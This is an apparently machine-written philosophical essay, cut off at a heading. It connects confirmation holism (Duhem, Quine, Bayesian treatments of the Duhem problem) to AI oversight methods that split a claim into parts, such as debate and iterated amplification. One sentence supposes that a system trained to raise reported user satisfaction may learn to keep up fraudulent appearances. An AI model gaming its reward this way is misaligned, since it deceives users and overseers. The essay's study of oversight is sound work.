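# Is Justification Local? Confirmation Holism and Oversight by Decomposition

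## What it means to check a claim by checking its parts

The claim that a drug lowers mortality is too big to check all at once, so people ask smaller questions, such as whether the trial assigned the drug at random, whether it counted the deaths correctly, and whether the analysis followed the plan. If the answers are good, they accept the claim. This assumes that justification is in some sense local, so that checks on the parts add up to a check on the whole. Confirmation holism, a family of views in the philosophy of science, seems to imply that they do not. The disagreement matters in practice because several proposals for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors split a hard claim into small ones that a person can judge.

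### A drug trial as a tree

Take dexamethasone, a steroid. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group (2020), in *Dexamethasone in hospitalized patients with covid-19*, reported that 482 of the 2,104 patients assigned to the drug died within 28 days, or 22.9%, against 1,110 of the 4,321 assigned to usual care alone, or 25.7%. The claim at the top of the tree is that dexamethasone lowers mortality among patients in hospital with Covid-19. The questions under it might look like this:

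- Did chance decide who got the drug?
  - Was the order of assignments random?
  - Could the staff enrolling patients have known the next assignment?
  - Do the groups differ at the start by more than chance would explain?
- Did the trial count deaths correctly?
  - Do the investigators know what happened to all, or nearly all, of the patients?
  - Did they look for deaths in the same way in both groups?
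- Did the analysis follow the plan?
  - Did the investigators fix the plan before they saw the results?
  - Did they pick the reported figure out of several possible ones?

Medical reviewers use a fuller version of this tree. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews of medical evidence, recommends to its reviewers. It has five branches: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcomes, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. Each branch contains small, mostly factual questions, which reviewers answer with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no", or "no information". An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed verdict on each branch, and the worst branch verdict becomes the verdict on the whole result. Reviewers still have some room to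 judge the result as a whole, because they may override the algorithm if they give reasons, and they may decide that moderate concerns in several branches add up to a high risk of bias.

*Justification* is whatever makes it reasonable to accept a claim. A *premise* is a claim that someone offers in support of another claim, and a *subquestion* is a question whose answer serves as a premise. The *judge* is the person or weaker model that decides, with limited judgement, whether to accept the claim. A *leaf* is a subquestion that the judge answers directly, without splitting it. Which subquestions are leaves depends on the judge. A trial statistician can tell from a paragraph of the methods whether the order of assignments was random, while someone else may need to ask three more questions.

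An argument needs support for the step from its premises to its claim, as well as for the premises themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of someone who predicts that Fred will die soon because a line on his palm is short. Even if the line is short, the prediction is unjustified without some reason to think that palm lines are related to length of life. More generally, being justified in believing P on the basis of E requires justification for E and for thinking that E makes P probable. In the trial, a judge needs reason to believe that the assignments were random and also needs to understand why that matters. Random assignment gives the groups, on average, the same prognosis, so a later difference in deaths is evidence that the treatment had an effect. Some philosophers reject the requirement of justification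 for thinking that E makes P probable, because they think it confuses having justification with being able to show that one has it. This objection has less force for a judge deciding whether to accept someone else's argument, because the judge is asking to be shown the justification.

### Three senses of local justification

*Stepwise checking* means judging each step of an argument by looking only at that step and its immediate premises. For example, the judge decides whether "the order was random and nobody could foresee it, so chance decided who got the drug" holds, and carries nothing over to the next step. Cochrane's reviewers follow a similar rule. Their answer to one question should not affect their answers to the others, except by determining which questions come next.

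*Spot checking* means accepting or rejecting a whole argument after examining only a few of its steps.

*Separability* is a property of an answer to a subquestion, not something a judge does. An answer is separable when others can use it without the evidence behind it and lose nothing relevant. For example, the statistician's answer "yes, chance decided who got the drug" is separable if the doctor would do no better with the full enrolment records.

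An argument can be local in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose the case for the drug has twenty steps, a competent judge could settle each one in isolation, and exactly one is bad. A judge who checks every step will reject the argument. A judge who spot-checks three steps at random will miss the bad one 85% of the time and, if the worst branch sets the verdict, will then get the whole argument wrong. A few checks would be enough only if errors were common, or if someone who knew where the error was could point the judge to it.

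One step can sometimes settle the matter even though nobody can judge that step in isolation, as with missing data. Higgins and colleagues imagine a treatment group of 1,000 patices in which the investigators know the outcome for 900, of whom 18 died, a mortality of 2%. If 20 of the 100 missing patients also died, the true mortality is 3.8%, nearly double. There is no sensible threshold for "small enough", because the effect of the missing outcomes depends on how common deaths are, and that information is in another part of the tree. A judge can tell whether the step "few outcomes are missing, so the missing ones do not matter" holds only with the rest of the trial in view, and may then find in this one step sufficient reason to reject the result.

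Separability can fail even when every step looks sound. Suppose a doctor is treating a patient who is in hospital with Covid-19 but breathing without help. The doctor asks whether dexamethasone lowers mortality in hospital patients with Covid-19 and is told yes. That answer is true, and the steps under it pass. The doctor's next step, applying the answer to this patient, also looks fine because the patient is in hospital with Covid-19. But the RECOVERY group found lower mortality only among patients who were on oxygen or a ventilator when they entered the trial. The review *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* reports that mortality among ventilated patients was 29.3% on the drug and 41.4% on usual care. Among patients with no respiratory support, it was higher on the drug, at 17.8% compared with 14.0%. This difference is uncertain (the rate ratio is 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval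 from 0.92 to 1.55), so it does not establish harm. Still, the result for these patients, which the "yes" left out, removes the doctor's reason to expect a benefit.

A planner who wants to know how many deaths a policy of treating everyone would have prevented may need only the same "yes" with the average attached. So whether an answer is separable depends on the question someone wants to use it for. Higgins and colleagues draw a related distinction within trials between the effect of being assigned a treatment, which is the right figure for health policy, and the effect of taking it as the protocol specifies, which is the right figure for a patient deciding whether to take it. Both are called the "effect", so a subanswer that doesn't specify which one is meant is easy to misuse.

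Conversely, an answer can be separable even when checking part by part would not have reached it. To judge whether the two groups look at the start as chance would have left them, a reviewer has to consider the table of patients' characteristics as a whole. A reviewer who goes through it row by row could find every difference small and fail to notice that all of them favour the drug group. Yet once somebody has read the table as a whole and concluded that randomisation worked, the next step may need only that conclusion and not the table.

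### Where support comes from

The tree stops at its leaves, and philosophers disagree about what justifies them. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without depending on any other belief, and that all the rest ultimately depend on these. Their main argument is that if every belief needed support from another, the chain of reasons would have to go on forever or circle back on itself, and neither seems able to justify anything. Coherentists reject the assumption that support runs in one direction. They hold that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, because its members support each other, and that a single belief is justified by fitting into that system. Olsson (2003), in *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, gives C. I. Lewis's comparison with witnesses in court, where no single testimony would be enough for a verdict but several together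 can be if they agree. The standard objection is that a system of beliefs can be coherent and have nothing to do with the world. Most of the influential coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, which brings some of their views considerably closer to foundationalism.

A leaf is only a point where some judge is content to stop, not a foundation in this sense. A reviewer who answers that the order of assignments was random still relies on the published methods, and so on the honesty of the people who wrote them. A coherentist can therefore use trees as freely as a foundationalist can.

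Confirmation holism, which philosophers trace to Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, is roughly the view that evidence supports or refutes bodies of claims rather than single claims. The lower death rate in the dexamethasone group supports the claim about the drug only together with other claims, such as that patients were assigned to the groups at random and that the deaths were counted correctly. If the death rates had been equal, a defender of the drug could have blamed the dose. Holism is a view about what evidence bears on, whereas stepwise checking and spot checking are things a judge does, so it takes some argument to get from holism to the conclusion it seems to imply, that a judge can't assess one branch of the tree by itself.

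### Why AI supervision raises the question

To train an AI system, people need to evaluate what it produces. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where a single person can neither do the work nor take in enough information to judge it. Waiting for the results takes years. Rewarding something easier to measure is risky because a system trained to raise reported user satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observe in *AI safety via debate* that even a short answer can have a flaw too subtle for a person to find. If people cannot judge an answer as a whole, a natural approach is *decomposed oversight*, in which they break the justification for the answer into parts and judge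 each part separately.

In *debate*, the method that Irving and colleagues propose, two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In a debate about dexamethasone, one system might defend the claim and the other attack it over missing outcomes. They would then argue about narrower and narrower details of that objection until they reached a point the judge could settle. The judge sees only one path through the tree of possible arguments, but Irving and colleagues argue that this path is evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents choose it. This rests on their central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

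In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a question with the help of several copies of an AI system. The person picks useful subquestions, hands them to the copies, and composes an answer after seeing the subanswers. Developers then train the system to predict the answers that this team produces, which makes the copies better, and repeat the process. To compare two designs for a public transit system, for example, the person might ask which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each, and each of these questions can be split further. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person coordinating several copies can do better than one copy alone. They require only that the subanswers help, even if the splitting is inefficient. Their experiments used five algorithmic puzzles and replaced the person with a hand-written program, so they don't show whether people can split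 real questions in this way.

*Factored cognition* is the more general idea of breaking reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. The research organisation Ought, in *Factored Cognition*, describes contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture". It considers which questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer, and then which you could answer if, in those 15 minutes, you could also delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes of its own. If every copy also had 100 assistants, there would be 10,000 at the second level and a million at the third, and Ought asks which questions would still be out of reach. This approach is attractive for oversight because people could supervise the steps of the reasoning directly. Ought describes the usual alternative as training a system end to end and supervising only its final results.

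The *factored cognition hypothesis* is the conjecture that small subquestions which a person can judge are enough to answer every question of interest, or to defend every true answer. To answer a question with the basic form of amplification, the person has to find a good way of splitting it. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, an online introduction to both methods, raises the possibility that a good split exists but the person is not clever enough to find it. In debate, where AI systems defend answers, the systems also find the split, and the person at most has to judge whether it is valid. The guide also notes that for amplification the hypothesis has to hold at every level of difficulty. If people cannot break the hardest questions into merely hard ones, progress may stop there, even if the lower levels work well.

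The hypothesis does not specify which sense of locality it requires. A person could judge the doctor's subquestion and did so correctly, but the answer was still misleading. In debate, the judge sees one path, so debate seems to depend on spot checking. Amplification passes bare answers up the tree, so it seems to depend on separability. Both methods also require a person to judge single steps. The open questions are which of these senses each method needs and whether holism, stated carefully, rules it out.

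## The separate claims behind confirmation holism

Confirmation holism combines several claims, some much better supported than others. The claims would also have different implications for a judge working through a tree of subquestions. Most of them come from one argument about experiments in physics.

### Duhem's argument

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist who wrote about the history and philosophy of science in the early twentieth century, asks in *Physical Theory and Experiment* how a physicist could show that a single proposition is false. One of his examples is a proposition by F. E. Neumann about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Otto Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, two beams of light meeting near a glass plate should produce alternating light and dark bands parallel to the glass. Wiener set up the beams, found no such bands, and concluded that Neumann was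 wrong.

Duhem's objection goes in three steps:

1. Wiener could not derive the bands from Neumann's proposition alone. He also assumed, among other things, that light consists of vibrations at right angles to the ray, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light, and that a photographic plate darkens according to that brightness. These are *auxiliary hypotheses*, background assumptions needed to derive a prediction from the hypothesis under test.
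2. Call the hypothesis H, the auxiliaries A and the predicted observation O. H and A together imply O, and O did not happen. All that follows is that H and A are not both true.
3. So the experiment does not, by itself, show that H is false. Anyone who blames H is taking A for granted, and the conclusion is only as secure as their confidence in A.

Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's proposition by giving up the assumption about kinetic energy and measuring brightness by average potential energy instead.

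Duhem concluded that physics has no crucial experiments, meaning experiments that settle a dispute between two hypotheses. Newton and his followers thought that light was a stream of particles, which implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, and some physicists took this as proof that light is a wave. Duhem replied that the result counts against the whole Newtonian system, which includes assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the particles. He added that refuting the particle theory would not prove the wave theory, because there might be a third theory that nobody has thought of. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a draft encyclopedia entry, treats these as separate problems. Only the problem of which assumption to give up comes from holism. Unknown rivals would be a worry even if hypotheses could be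 tested one at a time.

Duhem thought that a physicist with a faulty theory was like a doctor, who can't dissect a patient and has to work out what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine the pieces until he finds the broken one. Decomposed oversight is an attempt to let a judge find errors the way the watchmaker does, by examining the pieces separately.

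Duhem also considered a method of building theories that resembles checking a tree from the leaves up, in which scientists accept a hypothesis only after observation has established it and use only accepted hypotheses. Newton believed he had obtained the law of gravity this way, from Kepler's laws of planetary motion. But Duhem pointed out that the law of gravity contradicts Kepler's laws. Kepler's orbits are exact ellipses, but if all bodies attract each other, the planets pull one another slightly off them. A judge who checked the step from Kepler to Newton would be right to reject it, even though Newton's theory had excellent support. That support came from comparing the calculated deviations with the observed ones, which involves the whole theory at once, along with the optics of telescopes.

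Duhem restricted his argument to physics. A physiologist can cut a nerve root and see whether the limb still moves without relying on physical theory, although even a physiologist needs that theory to use a thermometer. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, agrees that the argument has limits but thinks Duhem drew them in the wrong place. Astronomers could refute Kepler's claim that planets move in ellipses by observing a planet at many positions that don't lie on one, without needing the rest of physics. Newton's first law, that a body keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it, can't be refuted this way, because if a body speeds up for no visible reason, one can always suppose an undetected force.

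### Quine's extension

The American philosopher W. V. Quine took the argument much further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which rejects the idea that each statement has its own range of experiences that would count for or against it. Statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", and that body is the whole of science, including mathematics and logic. Quine compares it to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience conflicts with it, we have to change something, but we have a lot of choice about what. Quine concludes that we can keep any statement, whatever we experience, if we change enough elsewhere, and that no statement is immune to revision, not even a law of logic.

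Quine thought that when people revise their beliefs, they prefer to disturb the rest as little as possible. Someone who looks for the brick houses on Elm Street and finds none will normally give up the belief that the houses are there. They could keep that belief and explain the experience as a hallucination, but hardly anybody would.

The claim about the whole of science is hard to accept as it stands. Gillies considers the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier, who used Newton's laws and many other assumptions to draw conclusions about the orbit of Uranus. They did not assume that bees collect nectar to make honey, though that statement might well have appeared in a scientific treatise of the time. Quine seemed to concede the point in 1991, when he regretted his "needlessly strong" version of holism and referred instead to clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something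 observable.

Most commentators see this as a change of mind. Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, argues that it was mainly a change of emphasis, and distinguishes three broad claims in Quine's early holism. The first is that every prediction involves all of science. The second is that every statement is open to revision in principle, which requires only that each statement plays a part in some prediction. The third is that the sciences, including mathematics, form one connected system. Verhaegh finds that Quine kept the second and third claims throughout his career. Quine also continued to call the first true in a "legalistic" sense, because one can always respond to a failed prediction by revising the logic or the language that all the sciences share. He stopped stressing it because his arguments didn't need it.

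Verhaegh's reading fits the later passages well, since Quine repeatedly adds that the strong claim is defensible in this legalistic way. But it doesn't help much with the bee example, because changing one's mind about honey would not rescue a prediction about Uranus, though changing the logic might.

### Five claims and the gaps between them

Morrison, in *Evidential Holism*, surveys the literature and separates claims that philosophers often run together. Five of them matter here:

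- **Prediction:** only bodies of statements imply observations, and single hypotheses do not.
- **Confirmation:** an experiment raises or lowers the support for a body of statements, not for single statements.
- **Falsification:** a failed prediction refutes a body of statements, not a single statement.
- **Blame:** a failed prediction does not show which member of the body is false, and in principle it could be any of them.
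- **Revision:** experience could lead us to revise any belief.

(Morrison's sixth claim is that values and preferences help determine whether evidence has confirmed or refuted a statement.) Almost everyone accepts some version of the claim about prediction. The others follow from it only with extra assumptions, and philosophers dispute most of those assumptions. In an earlier paper, *Just how controversial is evidential holism?*, Morrison (2010) called the most cited form of holism entirely unmotivated but defended two milder forms.

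Morrison reports that the philosopher Alan Weir objects even to the claim about prediction, arguing from the compactness of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Compactness means that if a set of premises T entails O, then some finite subset of T entails O. Morrison misstates this as *every* finite subset of T entailing O, which would mean that a prediction never needs the whole theory. The misstated version is false, since "All planets move in ellipses" and "Mars is a planet" together entail that Mars moves in an ellipse, but neither does so alone.

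Compactness shows that no deduction needs infinitely many premises. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a prediction requires every sentence of an infinite theory, but not for Duhem, whose groups of hypotheses can be finite. Nor does it show that one hypothesis is enough to deduce a prediction. For a finite but very large theory, the better argument against Quine's early claim is that a proof uses only the premises that occur in it.

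The claim about prediction has one trivial exception. A sentence that joins all the necessary premises with "and" implies the observation by itself. What counts as a single claim, or as a single leaf of a decomposition tree, therefore depends partly on how people write it down.

The step from prediction to confirmation assumes that whatever makes a prediction is confirmed when the prediction comes true. Morrison notes that most theories of confirmation reject this. The step from prediction to falsification assumes that predictions are deductions. Many philosophers think that scientific theories usually just make observations more or less probable, in which case a failed prediction doesn't strictly refute anything. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, therefore restates the problem of blame as one about how far a bad result should lower confidence in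 H and in A. If a failed prediction does refute the group, the claim about blame follows easily, because the failure alone does not show which member is at fault.

The largest gap is between the claims about blame and revision. Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science, argued that saving H after a failed prediction requires new auxiliaries, A′, that together with H imply what actually happened. Logic doesn't guarantee that such auxiliaries exist, and Morrison adds that nobody has a general proof that they do and that none seems possible. They are easy to guarantee if words can change their meaning. In Grünbaum's example, which Verhaegh retells, someone could keep saying that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic. Grünbaum concluded that the thesis is either false or trivial. Quine replied in 1962 that the thesis, as he had used it, was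 probably trivial. He accepted this because he doubted that there was a sharp line between changing a belief and changing a meaning.

Verhaegh treats this as an objection to holism about falsification, but it seems more damaging to the idea that we can save any hypothesis. Even if nobody can find a suitable A′, the failed prediction still shows only that H and A are not both true. H may be left with no explanation of the result, but that is different from being shown false. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem never held that one can always save a hypothesis, only that no experiment conclusively refutes it in isolation. Duhem did write that physicists could undoubtedly have built a particle theory of light that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to, but this is a guess about one case.

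### Neptune and Vulcan

In the nineteenth century, astronomers twice found that a planet did not move as Newton's theory implied, and Leverrier blamed the same kind of auxiliary assumption both times. As Gillies explains, Newton's theory consists of three laws of motion and the law of gravity, which imply nothing observable about the solar system without auxiliary assumptions. For example, one must assume that only gravity acts on the planets, that the Sun is much heavier than they are, and that there are no unknown planets nearby.

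The first case was Uranus, then the most distant known planet, whose observed orbit didn't match the calculated one. Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated the mass and position an eighth planet would need to disturb Uranus in the observed way. In 1846 observers found Neptune 52 minutes of arc, slightly less than a degree, from the predicted position.

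The second was Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, was moving round the Sun slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the discrepancy at 41.24 seconds of arc per century, plus or minus 2.09. Leverrier had proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, whose mass and orbit would account for the difference, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Albert Einstein proposed replacing Newton's theory with general relativity, which gave a figure of 42.89 seconds, within Newcomb's margin of error.

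| | Uranus | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Failed prediction | Its orbit | The movement of its perihelion |
| Auxiliary blamed | No unknown planet beyond Uranus | No unknown planet inside Mercury's orbit |
| Proposed planet | Neptune | Vulcan |
| Result of the search | Found in 1846 | Never found |
| What changed in the end | The auxiliary | Newton's theory |

The logic was the same both times. Vulcan even met Grünbaum's requirement, because a planet with the right mass and orbit would have produced the observed motion. The cases differed in the further evidence about the auxiliary. Astronomers found a planet where Adams and Leverrier said it would be, but none where Leverrier looked for Vulcan. This evidence also relied on auxiliaries, such as assumptions about telescopes, but astronomers had good reasons to trust those whatever they thought of Newton's theory. So they could investigate one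 suspect more or less separately, as a watchmaker would. Finding Neptune showed that the list of planets was wrong, but not that Newton's theory was right.

A determined Newtonian could still have said that Vulcan was there but too dark to see. Larry Laudan's objection to strong versions of holism applies to this reply. According to *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he argues that their defenders show only that keeping a hypothesis is logically possible, but write as if they had shown that it is always reasonable. Even if logic alone doesn't settle whether to keep a hypothesis, logic together with the ordinary principles of good scientific reasoning may settle it.

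Duhem would have agreed. He thought that scientists rely on what he called *good sense* when logic doesn't settle a question, and that after Foucault's experiment it would have been unreasonable, though not illogical, to keep defending the particle theory. But good sense is fallible. Gillies notes that it would have seemed reasonable to explain such a small error in Mercury's motion by changing an auxiliary hypothesis, and that Duhem rejected relativity.

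The encyclopedia entry defends Quine by pointing out that principles of good reasoning are part of the web of belief, and so are open to revision. This matters if the aim is to justify those principles from scratch, but a judge who has to decide about a drug trial can take them for granted. In practice, a greater difficulty is that the principles may settle which belief to revise without making the decision local, because simplicity and minimal disturbance are properties of whole systems of belief. Duhem describes a physicist who finds that a falling body does not accelerate quite uniformly, and who blames air resistance instead of the law of falling bodies. The choice is reasonable because giving up the law would mean rebuilding a large and successful theory. Someone who had seen only the measurement and the law could not know that.

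Sometimes, though, the relevant reasons are local. Verhaegh discusses Sober's example of a woman taking a pregnancy test. The result depends on assumptions about how the test works, but she already has evidence for those. Neither outcome should change her confidence in the test's reliability, since that would take a different experiment. Verhaegh replies on Quine's behalf that she could logically give up the assumptions instead of accepting the result, which is true but gives her no reason to do so.

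### How large is the group, and do its parts get a share?

For each of his claims, Morrison asks how large the body of statements is. On a *global* reading, it is the whole of science. On a *moderate* reading, it is something smaller, such as one theory and the auxiliaries used with it. Anyone who takes the moderate view has to explain what sets the boundary. For predictions, a reasonable answer is that the body includes only the premises used in the derivation.

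The other choice is whether one can divide the support for a whole among its parts. *Distributivists* think so, while *non-distributivists* think it makes no sense to ask how well supported a single statement is. Morrison shows that the non-distributive view is different from holism about confirmation, though the two are easy to confuse. An experiment might bear directly only on a whole theory, and scientists could still use other considerations, including the probabilistic methods in the next section, to work out how much support each part deserves.

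The disagreement is older than Quine. Achinstein (2018), in *Holism vs. Particularism*, traces it to two nineteenth-century philosophers. William Whewell thought that evidence supports only whole systems, while John Stuart Mill thought that a system is not established until each hypothesis in it has support. Achinstein defends a version of Mill's view, which suits a tree of subquestions better than Whewell's does.

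In *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, Boge argues that support for a hypothesis often fails to reach its parts. A hypothesis cannot be more probable than anything it implies. If h implies c, c starts with a probability of 0.3, and the evidence never raises it, then the probability of h cannot rise above 0.3. Boge argues that support for the whole cannot raise the probability of a part if the evidence favours a rival hypothesis without that part at least equally, and that science typically has such rivals. Boge is concerned with broad hypotheses such as Maxwell's equations, which make claims about what electric currents and fields are as well as how they are related. A claim about whether a trial counted its deaths correctly is much narrower, and people can usually check it without first settling whether the drug works.

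### What each claim would mean for a judge

Holism about prediction would mean that each step needs more premises. "Dexamethasone works, so fewer patients in the drug group will die" is a poor step until someone adds that the dose was high enough, that the groups were comparable, and so on. Stepwise checking still works once those premises are included. Spot checking becomes less reliable because there are more places where an error could be missed. Separability is unaffected because it depends on what an answer leaves out, not on how many premises support it.

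Holism about falsification does not defeat any of the three. Equal death rates in the trial would have shown only that either the drug does not work or an auxiliary assumption is false, and a judge can see that from the step alone.

Holism about blame would defeat spot checking that starts from a failed prediction, because the judge would know that the group of claims contains an error but not which few to examine. Independent evidence about the auxiliary assumptions would narrow the search.

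Confirmation holism threatens stepwise checking where evidence enters the tree. A judge who sees only the hypothesis and the experimental result can't work out how much support the hypothesis has gained, because that depends on the rest of the group. But someone who sees the whole group may be able to work it out and pass on the answer. So separability can still hold, as long as support is divisible.

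If any belief is open to revision, no answer is permanent. This is compatible with all three kinds of local justification, because the judge can recheck an answer part by part when new evidence appears. But people who rely on an answer need to be told when the evidence behind it has changed.

The size of the group and whether support can be divided matter more than any of these claims alone. If the groups are moderate in size but support can't be divided, the judge can treat each group as one large leaf. Checking by parts then fails inside a group but can still work between groups, as long as they don't share too many assumptions. If the group is the whole of science but support can be divided, stepwise checking fails because every step depends on everything else. A judge could still examine just a few claims, with enormous effort, and other people could use the answers.

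Only the global, non-distributive form threatens all three senses at once. If it were true, the whole would be the only unit of confirmation, so no one could judge a step apart from the rest, examine a sample of steps, or pass on an answer about a part. Quine's 1951 wording comes close to this form. But Duhem never extended the group of hypotheses tested together to the whole of human knowledge, and Morrison points out that Quine later accepted that scientists can use probability and statistics to assess single statements.

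## Assigning credit and blame to single hypotheses

When a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't settle how much less to believe each claim used to make it. Probability theory can give an answer, but someone has to supply several numbers first, and much of the dispute is about where they come from.

Most attempts are *Bayesian*, meaning that they treat probabilities as degrees of belief. A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability they should give it afterwards. A *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true. To calculate the posteriors, one lists the possibilities, multiplies the prior of each by its likelihood, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

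### The moon's acceleration

Astronomers had noticed that the moon seemed to be speeding up very slowly in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this, and scientists took the agreement as a triumph for the theory. John Couch Adams later found an error in Laplace's mathematics. With the error corrected, the theory no longer predicted the observed rate, so the observation now counted against it. Scientists nevertheless treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that this response was rational, though it looks dogmatic.

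Let H be Newton's theory and A the auxiliary hypothesis that nothing changes the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Astronomers told the time by the Earth's rotation, so if tidal friction slows the Earth, the moon will appear to speed up. H and A together imply that the moon speeds up at a different rate from the observed one, E. Dorling guesses that a typical mid-nineteenth-century scientist would have given H a prior of 0.9 and A 0.6. He also assumes that H and A are probabilistically independent.

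The likelihoods take more work:

- If H and A are both true, E is impossible.
- If A is false, some unknown influence on the Earth's rotation could have produced almost any rate. It would take luck to match the observed one in direction and to within 10%, and Dorling puts the chance at 1/20, whether or not H is true.
- If A is true and H is false, a rival to Newton's theory has to account for the moon. Most serious rivals couldn't, because their equations work the same way forwards and backwards in time and so allow no long-term speeding up. Others, such as theories in which gravity travels at a finite speed, tended to imply an effect that was vastly too large. Dorling thinks a scientist would have given about 2% of the probability of all the rivals to theories that produced roughly the right effect. Such a theory would still need the same luck to get the figure right, so the likelihood is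 1/50 × 1/20, or 1/1,000.

| | Prior | Likelihood of E | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| H false, A true | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| H false, A false | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The products add up to 0.02006, and dividing each of them by this total gives the last column. Newton's theory is true only in the first two rows, so its probability goes from 0.9 to 0.897. The auxiliary is true only in the first and third rows, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.003. (The tides do slow the Earth, so in this case the blame fell in the right place.)

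It is tempting to think that H survived because it started out more probable than A. Dorling thought so too at first, but then found that the difference in priors plays only a small part. His result is easier to see in terms of *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If r is the share of the rivals' probability that belongs to theories able to explain E without giving up A, then:

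new odds on H = old odds on H ÷ (1 + r × old odds on A)

new odds on A = old odds on A × r × P(not H)

With r = 1/50, the odds on H go from 9 to 9 ÷ 1.03, or about 8.74, so the probability of H is again 0.897. The 1/20 dropped out because it multiplied every nonzero likelihood. Precision would have mattered if the prediction had succeeded, since an agreement with only a 1 in 20 chance of happening by luck is strong support.

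Dorling then varies the priors:

| Prior of H | Prior of A | Posterior of H | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.067 |

Even when A starts out much more probable than H, most of the blame falls on A. The small value of r protects H, because it means that giving up Newton's theory would hardly have helped to explain the moon's motion. The 2% estimate doesn't have to be accurate, since if r were ten times as large, H would still end up with a probability of about 0.87 and A with about 0.03.

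When plausible rivals predict the result that the theory got wrong, the blame falls on the theory instead. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, roughly as most rival theories would have predicted, and Marx had to be nearly certain of his auxiliaries to make the prediction at all. If a theory starts with a probability of 0.9 and its auxiliary with 0.99, and r is 1, the theory drops to about 0.08 while the auxiliary stays above 0.9.

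### Strevens's formula

Strevens (2001) argues in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. His alternative needs fewer numbers. It applies when the evidence E bears on H and A only by showing that they are not both true.

The new probability of H is then the probability that H is true given that the two are not both true. By the definition of conditional probability, this is P(H and not both) divided by P(not both). If H is true and they are not both true, A must be false, so the top of the fraction is P(H and not A), which equals P(H) × (1 − P(A given H)). The bottom is 1 − P(H and A). So:

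new P(H) = P(H) × (1 − P(A given H)) ÷ (1 − P(H and A))

If H and A are independent and have the priors from the moon example, 0.9 for H and 0.6 for A, then P(H and A) is 0.54. The new probability of H is therefore 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.78. Swapping H and A in the formula gives 0.6 × 0.1 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.13, for the auxiliary.

Under Strevens's formula, a failed prediction can't raise the probability of either claim, and the claim with the higher prior always keeps a larger share of its probability. Dorling warns against this rule. If H starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9, Strevens's formula mainly blames H, leaving H at 0.13 and A at 0.78. With the same priors and the same failed prediction, Dorling's calculation mainly blamed A, leaving H at 0.56 and A at 0.067.

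The two methods differ only in r, and setting r to 1 in Dorling's formulas gives Strevens's figures. So the simple formula is right about the moon only if the rivals to Newton's theory would have explained the moon's motion as easily as tidal friction did, and they would not have.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman raised an objection of this kind in 2005, arguing that Strevens's idealisation is much stronger than it appears and oversimplifies the problem. For the formula to give the correct posterior for H, E must be exactly as probable when H is true and A is false as it is when H is false. For it to give the correct posterior for A as well, E must be equally probable in all three of the cases that the failed prediction leaves open. Real evidence will rarely meet that condition.

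Strevens replied that they had misunderstood his claim. He meant the formula to isolate only the part of the evidence's effect that comes from refuting the conjunction. This is a fair defence of the formula, but anyone who wants to know what to believe needs the whole effect, and the part the formula leaves out is too large to ignore. In the moon case, the refutation alone lowers H from 0.9 to 0.78, while the rest of the effect brings H nearly all the way back up and lowers A from 0.13 to 0.003. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two solutions, also favours Dorling's.

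### Mayo's objection

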